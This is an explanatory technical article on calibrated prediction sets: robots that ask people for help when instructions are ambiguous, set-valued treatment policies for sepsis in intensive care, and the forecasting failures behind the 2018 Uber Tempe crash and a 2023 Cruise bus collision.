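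In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions. The target was 85%, and KnowNo stayed closest to it overall. It asked in 18% of tasks when the instruction used an unusual name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, in 69% when the direction was vague ("next to") and in 79% when the number was vague ("a few"). Scoring whole sentences instead of letters raised these rates to 32%, 82% and 100%, partly because a sentence's probability depends on its length.

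The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, so it relies on the model's probabilities being accurate. Another baseline repeats the question with 20 different prompts and counts the answers. It did well at lower success levels but took 20 times as much computation, and sometimes none of the 20 answers was correct. Task success on vague directions was only 35% when the language model was asked to write out the prediction set directly.

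Ren and colleagues also tested real robots. One sorted three toy foods according to a person's partly stated preferences, with 50 trials per method for KnowNo and Simple Set. The other fetched, stored and threw away objects in an office kitchen. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success so that they could compare how often each asked:

| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
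|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | matched | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asks | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | matched | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo chose the right plan about as often as guaranteed, but it asked for help at least once in nearly every sorting trial. In the kitchen, it completed fewer tasks than the target because the robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

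With a worse language model, KnowNo asks for help more often, but its coverage doesn't drop. When it used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content, KnowNo still planned correctly in 87% of the kitchen tasks but asked for help in 86% of them.

### What an average can hide

The 90% in the proof is an average over tasks, called marginal coverage. If 80% of a robot's tasks are routine and it covers 98% of those, it can cover only 58% of the rest and still average 90%. Conditional coverage would require 90% in each situation separately. No method can guarantee that exactly for every possible situation from limited data without further assumptions or uselessly large prediction sets.

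An engineer can calibrate separately for a few groups of tasks, such as those that involve heat, but each group needs enough calibration tasks of its own. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers this approach as Mondrian conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) develops a broader method that includes split conformal prediction as a special case.

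The average also combines tasks in which the robot asks with tasks in which it acts alone. Suppose it asks in 80% of tasks, and the sets in those tasks always contain the right action. All the errors then fall in the other 20%, so a robot with 90% coverage could be wrong half the time when it acts alone. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) found a less extreme case when they retested KnowNo with GPT-4 on household tasks that included safety hazards. It succeeded in 84.5% of tasks at an 85% target, but when it decided to act without asking, they judged 35% of those decisions overconfident or wrong. An engineer who cares about unsupervised mistakes has to measure the error rate on the tasks where the robot acts alone.

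The guarantee also requires deployment conditions to resemble those used for calibration. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a home with different appliances. In a test on 100 tasks with new objects and instructions, KnowNo succeeded on 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, again with a target of 85%. The five-point shortfall with GPT-3.5 could be chance, and a larger change in conditions could reduce success further. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a weaker guarantee for some non-exchangeable data, with an extra term subtracted from the coverage.

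Finally, the guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly. If people gave wrong answers to 5% of questions and the robot asked in 67% of tasks, success would fall by about three percentage points. A hurried person might also pick a potentially unsafe option, since 64% of KnowNo's prediction sets contained one on a set of purely safety-critical tasks.

### Reducing needless questions

Introspective Planning tries to improve the scores before calibration. Liang and colleagues first gave a language model 400 tasks with their valid options and had it explain why those options were valid. For a new instruction, the system retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model reasons about the new task in the same way before it scores the options. They also tested a version without calibration, in which the model writes out the valid options directly. These are the results for 200 tasks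 with GPT-4:

| Method | Success | Asked for help | Asked when the task was clear | Set exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 37.5% |
| Introspective Planning, calibrated | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 58.0% |
| Introspective Planning, uncalibrated | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 93.0% |

Success here means the set contained what the person wanted. The explanations removed most needless questions, but the version without calibration did better still. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and a guarantee, but it is smaller than it sounds because an engineer can also certify a fixed planner by testing it on fresh tasks. If the 200 tasks were such a test, 193 successes would give 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least about 93%, again assuming that future tasks resemble the tested ones. Calibration is more useful when the engineer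 wants to choose the error rate in advance.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the language model itself to produce smaller sets. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss when the set contains both the correct action and the most probable wrong one. The program recomputes the threshold periodically during training, and the engineer calibrates again before deployment. In the paper's planning tests, this reduced set sizes and the number of questions. But the penalty treats every action except the labelled one as wrong, so with ambiguous instructions it may push the model towards a single guess.

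### When more than one answer is right

"Bring me a fruit" has two correct answers if an apple and an orange are on the counter. For such tasks, KnowNo calibrates with the most probable correct option, so the set contains at least one acceptable action at the chosen rate. In one example, the set contained only the apple and the robot could fetch it without asking, which is sensible if the person would accept either.

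The same behaviour is risky when the person wants one particular option but hasn't said which. When told to put the soda in the drawer, KnowNo kept only the top drawer as an option, although there was also a middle one. The person happened to mean the top drawer. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. Zhang and colleagues' diffusion policies similarly dropped one direction in Push-T, but here the choice belongs to the person giving the instruction.

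Liang and colleagues tried to calibrate for the complete set of valid options. Their multi-label version asks the language model about every combination of options, such as whether A and C together are exactly the valid ones. With five options, there are 32 combinations. Calibration then keeps enough combinations to include the exactly correct one at the chosen rate. Liang and colleagues found the resulting sets very conservative and less useful than those from ordinary calibration. One likely reason is that the combinations kept can together include almost every option, so the robot can rule out very few.

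*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a simpler score for the same purpose, which is one minus the lowest probability given to any valid option. If both bowls in the earlier example were valid, KnowNo's score would be 0.45 and this score would be 0.69. Higher calibration scores admit more options, so the robot asks more often but is less likely to guess what the person wanted.

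The options in this system are movements that the robot can attempt, not just sentences. A diffusion policy proposes ten movements, a learned model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. The system merges identical descriptions and adds "none of the above". If the calibrated set contains only one movement, the robot executes it. If the set contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls, and the policy later learns from the correction.

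In a test where a real robot put a cup into one of two bins, the diffusion policy alone succeeded in 35% of trials. Choosing among its proposals without calibration raised success to 80% with clear instructions and 50% with ambiguous ones. Asking calibrated questions raised these figures to 85% and 65%, and learning from the corrections raised them to 90% and 80%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a five-point difference is one trial.

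People had to intervene in about 6% of steps, compared with 16% for a method based on ensemble disagreement. Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as a single step, which favours their method. Their guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and the descriptions are correct. Success stayed below the 85% target in simulation and in a harder block-insertion task, where contact was difficult to predict.

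### Learning from occasional corrections

A person who teaches a robot may change strategy over time, which breaks exchangeability. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, handle this by adjusting the threshold while the robot works. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around the robot's predicted action and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. The person's own action is the correct answer, but the robot sees it only at some steps. If p is the probability of seeing it, each observation changes the interval's half-width q by

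(γ/p) · (e − α),

where γ sets the size of the adjustment, α is the permitted error rate, and e is 1 if the person's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 on that side and a hit narrows it by 0.005. Nine hits balance one miss, which keeps the long-run error rate near 10%. Dividing by p makes up for the steps without feedback.

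This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, but only as a long-run average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite and that a robot could make many errors just after a change. In simulation, when the expert switched to a new goal, the share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with an ensemble method. When the expert never changed, the methods performed similarly. In a test with a real robot wiping a line off a whiteboard, the person teaching it switched from straight strokes to zigzags. ConformalDAgger asked for more help after the switch, and the retrained robot made clearer zigzags than one trained with the ensemble method.

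Like the wide Gaussian in the swerve example, an interval that spans two separate actions can show that the robot should ask, but it can't show which actions are safe. "Prediction regions for pedestrians and vehicles" discusses regions for whole trajectories and how a controller affects its own data.

### Calibrating on failed tasks

The methods so far calibrate on whether a set contains the right answer. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on whether the robot finishes its task, so failures of movement also count. A small network is trained to predict how far a robot model's action will be from an expert's. The robot takes the model's action if the predicted distance is below a threshold and the expert's action otherwise.

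To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues run every calibration task with each candidate threshold and count the failures. A candidate passes if a robot failing at the maximum permitted rate would be very unlikely to fail so few times. The test is stricter when there are more candidates, because there are more chances for one to pass by luck. With 200 tasks, 20 candidates, an 80% success target and 90% overall confidence, a candidate may fail at most 25 times, although the target would allow 40. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one with which the robot asked least often.

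They tested three robot models on four groups of LIBERO tasks and met the success target in 11 of the 12 combinations. The other combination succeeded 78.9% of the time against a target of 80%, a difference small enough to be chance. Two other results were less than a percentage point above their targets. Such narrow margins would be surprising after such a strict test unless the calibration used many more runs than in the example above.

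With one of the models, the robot used the expert for 49% of its decisions, and its average success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. When it asked equally often but at random, the rate was 65.5%, so it mattered when the robot asked. On the longest tasks, the expert made 66% of the decisions, but the success rate was only 42.7%, slightly above the 40% target. The expert was another trained policy, and no threshold can guarantee a success rate much higher than the available help makes possible.

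Liu and colleagues also add the expert's corrections to the examples the robot model consults. Over several rounds, the success rate rose and the robot asked for help less often. Each addition changes the robot's behaviour, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds and they recalibrate on fresh tasks. With 200 tasks and 20 candidates for each, recalibration takes 4,000 runs per round, many of which end in failure. That is practical in a simulator but not with a robot in someone's kitchen.

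## Sets of near-equivalent treatments in intensive care

An engineer can calibrate a household robot because a person can identify the correct choice, such as the right bowl. Hospital records don't identify the correct treatment, because they show which treatment a patient received and whether the patient survived, but not what would have happened with another treatment.

Sepsis is an infection severe enough to make organs fail. Doctors raise blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too much fluid can fill the lungs, and high doses of vasopressors can harm the heart. Researchers usually divide each treatment into five dose levels, which gives 25 possible actions every four hours. A reinforcement learning program uses past records to estimate Q*(s, a), the expected total reward if a patient in state s receives action a now and the best treatment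 from then on. The reward usually depends on survival.

A policy that picks one of 25 actions can hide good alternatives, even though it cannot average them. If it estimates a 95.0% chance of survival with 1.5 litres of fluid and 94.8% with 400 millilitres, it recommends only the 1.5 litres. A doctor worried about the patient's lungs would prefer the smaller dose, but the recommendation doesn't show that it is almost as good. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, therefore train a set-valued policy, which returns every action that is good enough and lets the doctor choose.

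### Small losses that add up

A set-valued policy π gives a non-empty set of actions π(s) for each state. Tang and colleagues value it as if the doctor always picked the worst action in the set, now and at every later decision:

V^π(s) = min over a in π(s) of Q^π(s, a),

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V^π(s′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If V*(s) is the value of the best possible treatment, the policy is ζ-optimal when

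V^π(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s) in every state.

The tolerance ζ limits how much value the doctor may lose by having a choice of treatments. At ζ = 0.05, even the worst sequence of choices must keep at least 95% of the best value.

It seems natural to keep every action with Q*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V*(s), but Q* assumes the best treatment at all later decisions. Suppose the best treatment gives a 90% chance of survival, and each decision also offers an alternative that multiplies this chance by 0.96. Each alternative is within the 5% tolerance on its own, so every set contains it. The worst case should stay above 85.5%, but it falls much further:

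| Decisions | Time | Survival if the doctor always picks the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 86.4% |
| 6 | 1 day | 70.4% |
| 18 | 3 days | 43.2% |

The near-greedy rule of Tang and colleagues prevents this by using the worst-case future of the set-valued policy itself:

π(s) = {a : Q^π(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) · V*(s)}.

With six decisions, the last set can include the alternative because 0.96 is above 0.95. The fifth set leaves it out, as do all the earlier ones, because choosing it at both of the last two decisions could lead to 0.96² = 0.92 of the best value. If the alternative lowered the value by only 1% each time, the last five sets could include it (0.99⁵ = 0.951) but the first could not. The rule thus uses up the tolerance on the latest decisions, even if doctors would find a choice more useful at the start.

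Tang and colleagues also tried a more conservative rule, based on the assumption that later decisions will use up the whole tolerance. In the example, this rule offers the alternative only at the last decision, even if the alternative is just 1% worse.

### Learning the sets

The program learns the sets by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next state:

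1. Estimate V* with ordinary Q-learning.
2. Take one step from the data: state s, action a, reward r and next state s′.
3. List the actions at s′ whose current Q is at least (1 − ζ)V*(s′).
4. Move Q(s, a) a small way towards r + γ · (the lowest Q on the list). If the list is empty, use the highest Q of any action at s′.

Ordinary Q-learning always uses the highest Q. Tang and colleagues prove that if no state can occur twice and no reward is negative, exactly one near-greedy policy exists and the program converges to it. The proof also requires the usual conditions for this kind of learning, including unlimited updates of every action in every state.

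When states can recur, there may be no set of actions that satisfies the rule. For example, in state 2, action R ends the task with a reward of 1, while action L leads to state 1, from which the best action leads back to state 2. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.2, an action in state 2 needs a value of at least 0.8 to be in the set. If the set contains only R, then L has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and should be added. But once L is in the set, the worst possible doctor chooses it every time and never reaches the reward, so L has a value of 0 and should be removed.

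In a simulated chain of four decisions with four actions each, a tolerance of 1% allowed an average of 1.5 actions per state, with a worst case of 99.0% of the best value. At a tolerance of 5%, the average rose to 2.75 actions and the worst case fell to 95.2%. On a grid with several routes to a goal, the near-greedy rule found alternative routes and stayed within small tolerances, while sets based on Q* exceeded those tolerances. In a chain where states could recur, the program converged at tolerances up to 10% but not at 20%. Discount factors close to 1 also made learning unstable.

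### Half the states had a choice

Tang and colleagues then used the records of 20,940 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public intensive care database. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and gave a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with γ = 0.99. Patients can return to an earlier state and some rewards are negative, so the guarantee does not apply. Tang and colleagues suggest adding the time to each state so that patients could not return to an earlier one, but with 18 time steps there would be 13,500 states, each with far fewer records.

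At a 5% tolerance, half the states had more than one acceptable action. Healthier patients had more options on average, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be because treatment matters less when a patient is stable. The reward scale may also contribute. With rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, and ignoring discounting, a survival chance p has a value of 200p − 100. At 95% survival, the tolerance allows a drop to 92.75%, but at 60% it allows a drop only to 59.5%. Below 50% the value is negative, so no action passes the test and the program uses the single best action. If the rewards were 100 and 0, the tolerance at 60% would allow a drop to 57%. Both scales rank treatments identically, so the number of options for the sickest patients depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

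The program often treated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients are so ill that heavy treatment and no treatment lead to similar outcomes. A doctor who compromised on a medium dose might choose an action outside the set, much as a regression policy steers between two safe swerves. However, a medium dose may be missing because doctors rarely gave it, not because it is worse, since Tang and colleagues excluded most actions with fewer than five records in a state. Even five records are weak evidence, because if 86% of patients survive, five in a row will survive nearly half the time.

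Depending on the method, the estimated value was 91.6 or 92.2 for the best single actions and 84.3 or 89.7 for the sets. The doctors' actual care had a value of 73.1. If we ignore discounting, the lower estimate for the best actions means that about 4% of patients would die instead of 13%. It is hard to believe that changing the doses of two familiar treatments would cut deaths by two-thirds, and the estimates are more likely biased. The figures for the sets also assume a random choice within each set, so they do not test the worst case that defines a ζ-optimal policy.

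### Rejecting seven doctors' choices in ten

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, replace the tolerance with a statistical test. They used 21,189 intensive care stays from the same database, 200 states and 30 actions, with a separate level for giving no vasopressor. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of patients and learn the value of every action from it. Repeat this 100 times.
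2. In each state, recommend the action with the highest value.
3. Compare each other action's 100 values with those of the recommended action, using a rank-sum test corrected for the number of comparisons.
4. Reject the actions that score significantly lower, accept the rest, and mark those that never occurred in the data as unobserved.

The doctor therefore sees a range of accepted doses, and can tell a dose that looks bad from one that nobody has tried. By this test, 69.9% of the actions doctors had taken were suboptimal with 99% confidence. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for short-term improvement in the patient's predicted risk of death, the figure was 64.0%.

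The two methods can give different results for the same dose. If thousands of records show that a dose is 1% worse than the best one, it falls within the tolerance but fails the test. A rare dose with a much lower but very uncertain value may pass the test even though it falls outside the tolerance.

The 99% is also weaker than it sounds, because the test treats the refits as independent evidence. Suppose the recommended dose has an average value of 0.88 over the refits and another dose has 0.85, both with a standard deviation of 0.04. If one value is drawn at random for each dose, the second dose comes out ahead about 30% of the time, so the data leave real doubt about which is better. With 20 refits, the test would typically give a p-value of about 0.014 and accept the second dose. With 100 refits, the p-value would be below one in a million and the test would reject it, even though no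 patients had been added. The test may therefore reject many choices that the records cannot reliably distinguish from the recommendation.

### What resampling cannot detect

A better test would still miss errors that are present in every bootstrap sample. The most important is confounding, in which something that affects the outcome also affects the treatment. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. If a state mixes mild and severe cases, more treatment looks harmful:

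| Patients | Survival with a low dose | Survival with a high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% of 900 | 95% of 100 |
| Severe | 60% of 100 | 70% of 900 |
| All | 91.5% | 72.5% |

In this invented example, the high dose helps severe cases and does no harm to mild ones, but the program would rank the low dose higher for everyone. Every resample would show about the same gap between the doses, and data from more patients would only increase the program's confidence. Ensembles have the same weakness.

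Liu and colleagues identified this bias and reduced it by grouping patients on combinations of measurements that best predict treatment and outcome. They acknowledge that some mixing remains. They also note that doctors who know more about a patient than the record contains may get better results than the program, even if the doctors' estimated value is lower.

One of the study's own comparisons suggests that the estimates are still biased. A policy of always giving the least fluid and no vasopressors had about the same estimated value as the doctors' care. If those estimates were accurate, the doctors' use of these treatments would have achieved nothing overall.

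### What doctors do and what works

Conformal calibration on past prescriptions can produce a set of treatments that contains the doctor's next choice 90% of the time. Because this set predicts what doctors do rather than which treatments are good, it includes common mistakes and leaves out good treatments that doctors rarely use. A set based on estimated treatment value can leave out what most doctors do, as the 69.9% figure shows, and its quality depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

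In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) instead define coverage by outcome, requiring that the set include at least one of the best treatments for the patient in a chosen proportion of cases. A set that lists every treatment always meets this requirement, so they also measure the average outcome when someone chooses from the set, which depends on how that person chooses. Suppose a set contains treatment A, with 90% survival, and treatment B, with 80%, and doctors have prescribed A three times as often as B. Expected survival is 85% if the choice is random, 87.5% if doctors follow their past prescribing, and 80% in the worst case, which is the measure Tang and colleagues use.

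One method computes a confidence interval for each treatment's average outcome and keeps every treatment whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. If the intervals are 85–93% for A, 80–88% for B, 60–78% for C and 50–95% for D, the set contains A, B and D. D may be very good or very bad, but its interval is too wide to rule it out. Doctors should therefore see the intervals as well as the list, because a treatment known to be nearly as good as the best calls for a different decision from one whose effect is unknown.

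Their other method uses conformal prediction, with the best treatment as the label. Nobody observes the best treatment, so a trained model estimates it. To allow for errors in these estimates, they replace a share r of the labels with random treatments, which usually enlarges the sets. The coverage guarantee holds if r is large enough, but the required r depends on unknown quantities.

In a simulation with four treatments, two were equally good for some patients and a third was best for the rest. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues counted how often each method's set included all of a patient's best treatments:

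| Method | All best treatments included | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Good single-treatment policy | 35% | 1.00 |
| Conformal sets from that policy | 82% | 1.49 |
| The same, with 10% random labels | 93% | 1.63 |
| Confidence intervals from a linear model | 92% | 1.62 |
| Confidence intervals from a regression forest | 100% | 2.64 |
| Conformal sets from a poor policy | 100% | 3.45 |

The sets in the last row ruled out almost nothing, which is why coverage alone is a poor goal. The methods were also tested on 32,480 real trauma records, where the decision was whether to give a massive transfusion. Their estimated results were all close to those of the doctors. The researchers' preferred version left the decision to the doctor in 15% of new cases. These methods cover a single decision, so they do not account for losses that add up over a stay. They also assume that the records contain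 everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

### Too few patients to compare

Off-policy evaluation uses records of care under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. Importance sampling, a common method, gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy. Suppose doctors agree with a single recommended dose 30% of the time, independently at each decision. Over six decisions, about 0.07% of patients (0.3⁶) would match throughout, or about three of the 4,189 patients in Tang and colleagues' test set. If a set of doses contains the doctor's choice 70% of the time, about 490 patients would match. A set-valued policy is therefore easier to evaluate, provided doctors keep choosing within the set as they did before.

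Other methods fill the gap with a model of how patients respond, but the model has to guess where there are few records. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that learning from fixed data can give such treatments falsely high values, and that a standard correction may not fully prevent this. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) compared three policies for setting ventilators. In the middle column, a score closer to zero means that the policy stays closer to recorded care:

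| Policy | Closeness to recorded care | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| HybridEDAC | −38.13 | −3.02 |
| FactoredCQL | −28.53 | −5.42 |
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | −6.90 |
| Doctors | – | −8.83 |

The policy with the highest estimated value had the least data to support it. The study favours HybridIQL, which has a smaller estimated improvement but mostly avoids untested actions.

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) also limits actions to those that past data support. It deals with machines that add oxygen to children's blood outside the body, and it learns a separate policy for each control on the machine. This could cause problems if good settings come in combinations, because separate policies might mix settings from different combinations.

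*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) has the same limits. It used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to learn when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor. The learned rule gives a single answer each hour, to start or not. In the external data, it would have started the drug in 87% of patients, whereas their doctors started it in 31%. The odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for confounding in several ways, but no doctor used the rule to treat a patient. According to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis had found no significant reduction in deaths.

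### From records to the bedside

A randomised trial addresses confounding by assigning treatments at random. Cleveland Clinic's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a randomised pilot trial that was recruiting 300 patients in March 2026, compares early vasopressin with standard timing. It may show whether earlier treatment is worth a larger trial, but it does not test the learned rule.

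The AI Clinician, a 2018 system whose data and design Tang and colleagues partly reused, has moved closer to clinical use. Its developers first showed its recommendations to off-duty doctors. Imperial College London then planned a study, *AI Clinician XP2*, to run the system live in four intensive care units with a total of 64 doctors and patients, in preparation for a large randomised trial. One registry lists the study's status as unknown, in an entry Imperial last updated in February 2023.

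Other studies examine how doctors respond to recommendations. HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU* reports that 24 intensive care doctors worked through past cases with the AI Clinician, and most used its advice in some of their decisions. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a University of Pennsylvania protocol with results due in 2026, describes a test of whether doctors can tell an AI system's treatment plans from human ones, though a plan that passes may not help patients.

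None of these studies measures whether patients do better when doctors choose from a learned set. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, found that across medicine many policies have been learned from old records, but there is little evidence from using them. Zhao recommends moving from tests on records to silent use, where the system runs but doctors don't see its advice, then to limited advice and controlled trials. Silent use can show how often a set contains the doctor's choice, but not which treatment doctors will pick once they see the set, and the set's value depends on that choice.

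## Crashes in which an automated car forecast another road user wrongly

An automated car that has misjudged where someone is going may have only a second or two to recover. Its software typically detects an object, labels it as a vehicle, pedestrian or something else, forecasts its path, and plans the car's own movement around that forecast. The other person could take any of several paths, so a car that prepares for only one can be unprepared if the person takes another.

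On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's internal data and published a timeline of the car's labels and forecasts in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

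### Five seconds of changing labels

The car was driving itself at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was walking from left to right. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the left lane |
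| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Without them it could not work out a direction of travel, and it usually forecast that the object would stay still. If the label lasted until the next update, the software combined the new history with a typical goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software always treated them as stationary.

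None of these forecasts put her in front of the car until the last 1.5 seconds before impact. The lane widths in the report imply that she was crossing at very roughly 1.5 m/s. A forecast made 4.2 seconds before impact that she would stay still was therefore off by about 6 m when the car hit her.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. It dropped that plan 0.3 seconds later, when it labelled her a bicycle again, forecast that she would move into the car's lane, and first detected an emergency. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because its planned route included a right turn.

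### Several paths for one label

Uber's software did not reduce each object to a single path. The NTSB found that it generated several possible trajectories, but only for the label that the object had at that moment. A forecast that allowed for doubt about the label would add up the possibilities:

P(path) = Σ over labels c of P(c) · P(path | c).

The software predicted a road user's path from its current label alone, P(path | current label), so the forecast could have several modes and still omit every path that belonged to a different label.

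Suppose the sensor data gave a 50% chance that the object was a vehicle, 30% that it was something unknown and 20% that it was a pedestrian, and that half of all pedestrians in that position would cross. Summing over the three classes gives a crossing path a probability of at least 10%, so a planner with the 1% risk budget from the corridor example would have to slow down. If the software classifies the object only as a vehicle, the forecast omits the pedestrian's crossing path, however many vehicle paths it generates.

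These numbers are invented. In Tempe, adding up the labels might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal when they were away from a crosswalk. It could predict a mid-block crossing only from the pedestrian's observed velocity, and only if it had kept the label "pedestrian" for a while. It never gave the woman that label, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider jaywalking.

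A much simpler change might have been enough. If the software had kept her earlier positions and assumed she would keep the same velocity, it could have predicted her path into the car's lane with a single-mode forecast, however it classified her. The crash is therefore good evidence against discarding an object's history when its label changes, but weaker evidence that the car needed a multimodal forecast.

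### Metres lost to the late forecast

The software's normal limit on braking was 7 m/s², and braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Stopping from 45 mph within these limits takes about 42 m. At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software forecast a bicycle moving along the left lane, the car was about 47 m away, so it could still have stopped without an emergency manoeuvre.

The car was about 22 m from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision. Braking within the normal limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m. Full braking from 22 m away might just have avoided the collision, or at least greatly reduced the impact speed, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold.

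The software instead withheld braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay, called action suppression, because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was to take over. But the operator got no warning when the delay began, and the car covered about another 19 m.

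By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the normal limits. The software was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the forecast, as the probable cause. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. In a later test at the same spot, a police officer could see a person in similar dark clothing from 194 m away. Investigators concluded that an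 attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

They also concluded that Uber's safety practices had contributed. The company assessed risks poorly, rarely checked on its operators, and did too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Its Advanced Technologies Group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

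Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that an independent braking system could have prevented her death despite the late forecast.

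After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed sharper braking, and kept Volvo's system switched on. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car identified a pedestrian 88 m away, forecast that she would cross, and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulated car avoided her, but Uber had changed so much else that we cannot tell how much the better forecast helped. The new software also labeled her correctly, so it may have avoided her without representing any uncertainty about what she was.

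### A bus that stopped and a pickup towed backwards

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked its view of the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

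Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports an impact at about 10 mph, with minor damage and no injuries. If the bus had stopped by then, a car braking at 7 m/s² would have needed only another 1.4 m to stop.

The software in Tempe discarded an object's history, while Cruise's software relied too long on earlier observations, even though the car could detect the bus's rear section slowing down. A rule to always keep the history would have helped in Tempe but not in the Cruise crash. Cruise's forecast also needed to allow for the hidden section having stopped, and to treat this as more likely as the visible section slowed.

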